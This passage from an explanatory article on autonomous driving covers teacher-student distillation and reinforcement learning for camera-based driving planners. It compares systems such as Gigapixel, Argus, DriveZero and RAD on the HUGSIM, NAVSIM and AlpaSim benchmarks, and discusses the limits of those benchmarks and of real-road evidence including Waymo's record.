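2. A much larger student network drives every vehicle in the drawn scenes, using only its camera views. At each situation the student reaches, the simulator makes a copy of the scene and lets the teacher drive on from there. The teacher's path becomes the student's training target.
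3. The student moves from drawings to photographs. Its perception part is retrained on pairs of images of the same moment, one a real photograph and the other a drawing made from the recorded positions.

The second stage applies DAgger, the method that stopped the kart from falling off its track, to a road where students drive all the cars at once. In a test with a lighter network, DAgger reached a driving score of 60 in about 3,000 times fewer steps than RL from the same images.

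In the third stage, a frozen copy of the student processes the drawing while a trainable copy processes the photograph. Training minimizes

L = L_plan + λ‖E_real − E_sim‖².

L_plan measures how far apart the two planned paths are. E is the set of numbers that the perception part passes to the planning part, so the second term pushes the numbers for the photograph and the drawing toward the same values. The planning part stays frozen, and training uses no human driver's path as a target.

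The team tested these choices on a simpler student that proposes a single path. The full method scored 33.2 on the HUGSIM benchmark, but the score fell to 18.5 without the second term and fell further to 15.8 when training could also change the planning part. Most of the transfer therefore depends on matching the two internal descriptions, and freezing the planning part seems to matter much less. The training traffic mattered too. A student that practiced as the only learner on the road scored 30.1, and one that copied the teacher without driving during training scored 18.6.

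### What HUGSIM measures

*HUGSIM* (2024) introduced a simulator that rebuilds recorded drives with 3D Gaussian splatting. This technique represents a scene as a cloud of small, colored, translucent blobs, which a computer can render as a photograph from positions the original camera never occupied. The planner's actions move the host, and the next images show the scene from its new position. The benchmark's HD-Score for a run is

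R × the average over time of NC × DAC × (5 TTC + 2 COM)/7,

where R is the share of the route completed. NC falls to zero in a collision and DAC when the car leaves the drivable area. TTC and COM score time to collision and comfort.

The HD-Score can be nearly the same for a crash as for a standstill. A car that drives half its route perfectly and then stops for good behind an obstacle scores 50. Another car reaches the same obstacle after 20 seconds and hits it, which ends the run. If it loses its time-to-collision points only in the last second, its average is (19 + 2/7)/20, or 0.96, and it scores 48.

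The traffic is also unlike traffic on a road, because almost none of the simulated vehicles behave like a driver who might let the host in. According to *PlanWAM* (2026), the Easy scenarios add no vehicles to the reconstructed scene, and the Medium ones typically add one that travels at constant speed. The Hard scenarios include some attackers, and in the Extreme ones several vehicles try to intercept the host's predicted path. Xiong and colleagues note that some attackers pass straight through other cars on the way.

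Gigapixel's best student scored 38.5. The best comparable planner trained on human trajectories scored 38.1, using the same network design and additional simulated training data. The difference amounts to about one and a half of the 345 scenarios, so the result is a tie. The same design trained without the extra data scored 35.7.

The planners also differ in driving style, which the average doesn't show. In the Extreme tier, the planner without the extra data scored 32.5 and Gigapixel's student only 21.6. The Gigapixel team found that the human-trained planner drives fast enough to outrun some attackers, while their student yields to them and gets stuck. Over the whole test, the human-trained planner's average speed at collision was 5.27 m/s, compared with 1.95 m/s for the student. *Beyond a Single Human Demonstration* (2026) counts 84 Extreme scenarios among the 345. Without them, the student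 would lead the 38.1-point planner by about 44 to 42.

### What NAVSIM measures

NAVSIM, the other common benchmark for camera planners, tests one plan at a time. The planner proposes a path based on images from a recorded moment, and the benchmark simulates that path for a few seconds without giving the planner new images. This improved on open-loop tests, which score a plan by its distance from the recorded drive. KE:SAI's *Making Progress Measurable* (2026) gives the example of a drive recorded at 100 km/h. A plan that stays in the lane at 70 km/h is on average 18.75 meters from the recording, while one that swerves 1.8 meters off the road at full speed is only 0.90 meters away. An open-loop test therefore rates the swerve as better, whereas a simplified NAVSIM score gives the slower car 0.70 and the swerving car 0.

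A newer version of NAVSIM adds images rendered from displaced positions, which test whether a planner can recover from a mistake. But the planner still never faces the results of its own earlier decisions. KE:SAI, which helped create NAVSIM, also points out that a planner can score well while being too slow or too large to run in a car.

Scores on the original version are now so high that they need careful reading. Wang reports 95.3 for the larger version of DriveZero, a camera planner from Xiaomi, and 94.8 for the human drivers in the recordings. The human drivers score 100 for avoiding collisions, staying on the road and time to collision, and lose nearly all their points on progress, where they score 87.5. DriveZero scores 99.2, 99.4 and 97.3 on the three safety measures and 92.5 on progress. It scores higher overall because it covers more ground, although it collides and leaves the road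 slightly more often.

The AlpaSim challenge, which KE:SAI organizes with NVIDIA and a Hong Kong research group, tests planners in a full closed loop in reconstructed scenes. It limits them to 16 GiB of GPU memory and requires a new plan every 0.1 seconds. Planner rankings change under these conditions. In the *Lao Siji* (2026) comparison, the planner with the best NAVSIM score came no higher than third on any closed-loop benchmark.

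That study also gives a reason for caution about closed-loop scores. It started from the model in openpilot, open-source driver-assistance software that people already use on public roads under supervision. The model scored 0.377 in AlpaSim, and further training inside the simulator raised its score to 0.907. Some of the gain probably comes from adapting to AlpaSim itself, because the original model scored badly there even though it steers real cars every day. The training may well have fixed real weaknesses too.

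### Teachers with too much information

A teacher that receives exact positions will brake for a cyclist hidden behind a van. The student's images show the van but not the cyclist, so it has to copy the braking without seeing the reason for it. The Gigapixel paper lists this as a limitation of its method.

In *Pictura*, Yin, Ramzi and colleagues (2026) trained a driving policy, Alberti, without a teacher. Their simulator renders flat-colored camera views at up to 500,000 agent steps per second on one GPU, which is fast enough to run self-play with PPO directly on the images. Alberti uses four cameras of only 96 by 54 pixels and trained for 50 billion steps, or about 35 million km of driving.

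The team compared Alberti with a policy trained the same way but on exact positions. They made 88,000 deletions across 16 scenes, removing one road user at a time, and measured how much each policy's probability of braking changed. Only the position-based policy reacted to the removal of road users that were completely hidden from its vehicle. At blind corners, Alberti slowed down whether or not a car was coming, while the position-based policy sped up when the hidden road was empty. A student that copied the position-based policy would learn to speed up at some blind corners and slow down at others, with no way to tell them apart.

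Despite its caution, Alberti collided more often in its own training towns than a position-based policy that lacked a few inputs no camera could supply (a rate of 0.060 against 0.037), and it ran far more red lights (0.058 against 0.009). Yin and colleagues suggest that the red-light violations happen because a traffic light covers too few pixels in such small images. But on road layouts from Waymo's recordings, Alberti reached 86% of its goals and the position-based policy reached 59%. The drawn views look much the same in both places, whereas exact lane widths and speeds differ.

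Alberti has driven only on drawings. In November 2026, the same laboratory moved on to photorealistic images with Argus. Yin, Ramzi and colleagues (2026) trained another policy on rendered drawings, froze its driving part, and replaced the part that processes drawings with a general-purpose image network. They then trained this network to give the driving part the same internal description for a photorealistic image as for a drawing of the same scene. They had also trained a comparison policy on exact positions with the same method, to see which policy would still work after the switch.

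| | Score in simulation, AlpaSim | Share kept with camera images, AlpaSim | Share kept with camera images, HUGSIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned from rendered views | 88.8 | 95% | 97% |
| Learned from exact positions | 90.9 | 66% | 75% |

This is the clearest evidence that what a policy observes while it learns to drive affects how well it transfers. It is less certain that learning from exact positions must hurt transfer this much. TerraTransfer also froze a position-based driving part and trained a new image encoder for it. On 88 HUGSIM scenarios, its camera version scored 49.0, or 94% of the original's 52.0. Xiong and colleagues trained the encoder to produce action probabilities similar to the original policy's and to treat two scenes as alike whenever that policy did, rather than to match every internal number. This method may lose less in transfer. Their original policy also scored well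 below Argus's rival on HUGSIM, though on a different set of scenarios, so it may have had less skill to lose.

DriveZero trains its student on recorded camera images, without a simulator. For each recorded frame, Wang lets a position-based RL teacher drive on from that moment, and the student learns to propose the teacher's path from the images. On NAVSIM, this student scored 93.61, slightly below the 93.92 from copying human drivers. The score rose to 94.41 when the teacher also drove toward other destinations from the same starting point. Human recordings lack these alternatives because they contain only the route the driver took.

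| System | What the RL policy received | How the camera version learned | HUGSIM, 345 scenarios | HUGSIM, 88 scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gigapixel | Exact positions | Imitated a teacher in drawn scenes, then adapted its perception | 38.5 | Not tested |
| DriveZero, larger version | Exact positions | Copied a teacher's paths on recorded photographs | 46.6 | Not tested |
| TerraTransfer | Exact positions | Kept the driving part and trained a new image encoder | Not tested | 49.0 |
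| Argus | Rendered camera views | Kept the driving part and trained a new image encoder | 54.1 | 62.1 |

The two score columns are not comparable, because the first is for the path the planner intended and the second is for the path the car drove, with a decision every 0.1 seconds.

Argus also needed little camera data. With 2.2 hours of reconstructed views, it scored 80.1 in AlpaSim, while the best planner trained by imitation scored 78.4 after learning from 1,800 hours of human driving. Argus learned to drive in about 5 million hours of simulated practice. But the camera images in these experiments were rendered from reconstructed scenes, and Yin and colleagues leave tests on images from deployed cars for later.

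### Reinforcement learning inside reconstructed scenes

Another approach runs RL directly in the photorealistic scenes, without the drawings. In *RAD*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) first trained a camera policy by imitation. They then reconstructed many risky clips from dense traffic, with one Gaussian-splatting model per clip, and continued training the policy in these reconstructions with PPO. Between RL updates, they trained it on human driving to keep its driving style close to a person's. The policy collided a third as often as policies trained by imitation.

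RAD's reward only penalizes the policy, for hitting a moving object, hitting a fixed one, or deviating too far from the human driver's path or heading. Any of these ends the episode, because the rendered images become unreliable afterward. The policy can therefore learn to avoid crashes while staying near the recorded path, but not by taking a different route. The other vehicles replay their recordings, so it cannot learn to negotiate with them.

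Simulation speed is the other limit. *AXE* (2026), a small team's entry in the AlpaSim challenge, describes PPO training in 48 simulators at a time with two decisions per second, whereas Gigaflow ran 38,400 worlds. The team froze the 48 million parameters of its imitation-trained planner and trained about half a million added ones, plus a value network. The planner can still drive through a red light because its training labels did not include traffic lights.

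*RAD-2* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) avoids rendering. Its simulator shifts the overhead map of features that the network computed from recorded images to match the car's new position. One network proposes several paths, and RL trains a second network to rank them, which is easier than learning a whole path from a single reward. The method cut collisions by 56% compared with a strong imitation-trained planner. *OPTED* (2026) reduces rendering by training a teacher without images, which then corrects a camera model while the camera model drives in AlpaSim.

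NVIDIA's AlpaGym is an open framework for RL in AlpaSim. It uses GRPO, an algorithm that samples several responses to the same situation and reinforces those that score above the group's average. *Taking Alpamayo to New Heights with Driving Foundation Models and Closed-Loop Training* also describes a learned traffic model for AlpaGym in which other cars respond to the host car, which addresses RAD's main weakness.

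Argus shows how much replayed traffic can distort a benchmark score. After self-play alone, its policy scored 61.1 on the AlpaSim track built from NVIDIA's recordings. Yin and colleagues then added training in recorded scenes, less than 1% of the total, and the score rose to 89.3. They attribute the gap to replayed cars hitting a cautious host from behind and to highway speeds in the recordings that the policy had not practiced. Unlike learning to drive faster, learning to avoid replayed cars is useful mostly in AlpaSim. The added training also lowered the policy's HUGSIM score from 75.7 to 71.2.

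### Reinforcement learning on real cars

In 2018 the British company Wayve trained a car by RL on the road, in an experiment it called *Learning to Drive in a Day*. The car had one camera and a randomly initialized network, and its reward was the distance it covered before the safety driver took control. It learned to follow a lane within a handful of episodes, with all the training done on board. A safety driver can make mistakes harmless when the task is to stay in a lane, but the same method would be reckless for merging, because the car would have to learn from mistakes that involve other people's cars.

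Later road tests use policies trained first in simulation. Wang reports that Xiaomi installed DriveRL, the teacher behind DriveZero, in a small fleet and ran it in real traffic, including on a crowded urban road. The test used DriveRL rather than the camera student. DriveRL received objects, lanes and a route from the car's existing perception and navigation software, so it did not have to adapt from drawings to photographs. To prepare the policy for imperfect inputs, the team mixed recorded output from the car's perception system into the training data and randomized the simulation heavily.

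For this deployment the team also turned on self-play, which uses copies of the policy as the other cars instead of rule-based traffic. Self-play had brought little benefit on nuPlan. They attribute that to the benchmark, where the other cars follow the IDM and don't reward natural interaction. The team published a demonstration video as evidence of the result, but no mileage or crash rate.

A crash-free record from a small fleet would be weak evidence of safety. If a fleet drives n kilometers without a crash, its true crash rate could still, at 95% confidence, be as high as about 3/n per kilometer. After 10,000 km, that allows one crash every 3,300 km. A fleet would need to drive roughly 2.5 million km without a crash to show that it matches the American average of one police-reported crash per 829,000 km.

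The RAD-2 team, from a Chinese university and the chip and software company Horizon Robotics, also tested on real vehicles and reports better perceived safety and smoother driving in city traffic. These are judgments about comfort and confidence, which matter to passengers but are weak evidence about rare crashes. In Tartu, Sisask and colleagues have not yet put their self-play policy on the road, and they name scale, reward design and partial observability as the main remaining challenges. The I-24 test, with a hundred cars, was larger than any of these, but its software controlled only speed.

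### Reinforcement learning in commercial systems

NVIDIA openly says that Alpamayo 2 Super, its driving model with 32 billion parameters, went through RL after its initial training. The company suggests that developers use it offline to teach smaller models that fit in a car, label data, and evaluate other systems. RL could then influence a car's driving indirectly, through the smaller model. As with Gigapixel and TerraTransfer, it is unclear whether much of the RL-trained behavior would carry over to the smaller model.

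Applied Intuition developed TerraZero and TerraTransfer, which it presents as research and has tested in simulation. Xiong and colleagues plan to add supervised training on real driving data to teach the policy about brake lights and hand signals, so a method designed to need no human demonstrations may still use some before it drives on real roads.

The best camera planners are still far from driving unsupervised, at least in simulation. In AlpaSim, the larger version of Argus covers 2.84 km between collisions or road departures that are its own fault, and the best imitation-trained planner in the same comparison covers 1.44 km. These distances are not road crash rates, since the scenes are reconstructions full of replayed cars, but they show that a planner can score 87 out of 100 and still fail very often.

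### Waymo's record

Carrying passengers without a driver is a much harder test. Fortune reported in November 2026 that Waymo had analyzed more than 270 million driverless miles through June and found 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had. The analysis is Waymo's own and depends on which human drivers count as comparable, but luck is unlikely to explain the difference over that many miles.

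The record reflects the whole service, including the sensors, the maps and the choice of where the cars may drive, so it can't be used as evidence for RL. Waymo's researchers have published work on RL, such as the BC-SAC study, but that doesn't show what software the fleet runs.

Crash rates also leave out some kinds of failure. On November 11, 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several of them entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo says there were no collisions or injuries, so these incidents would not appear in its injury statistics. The company paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year, but continued to give more than half a million rides a week on city streets.
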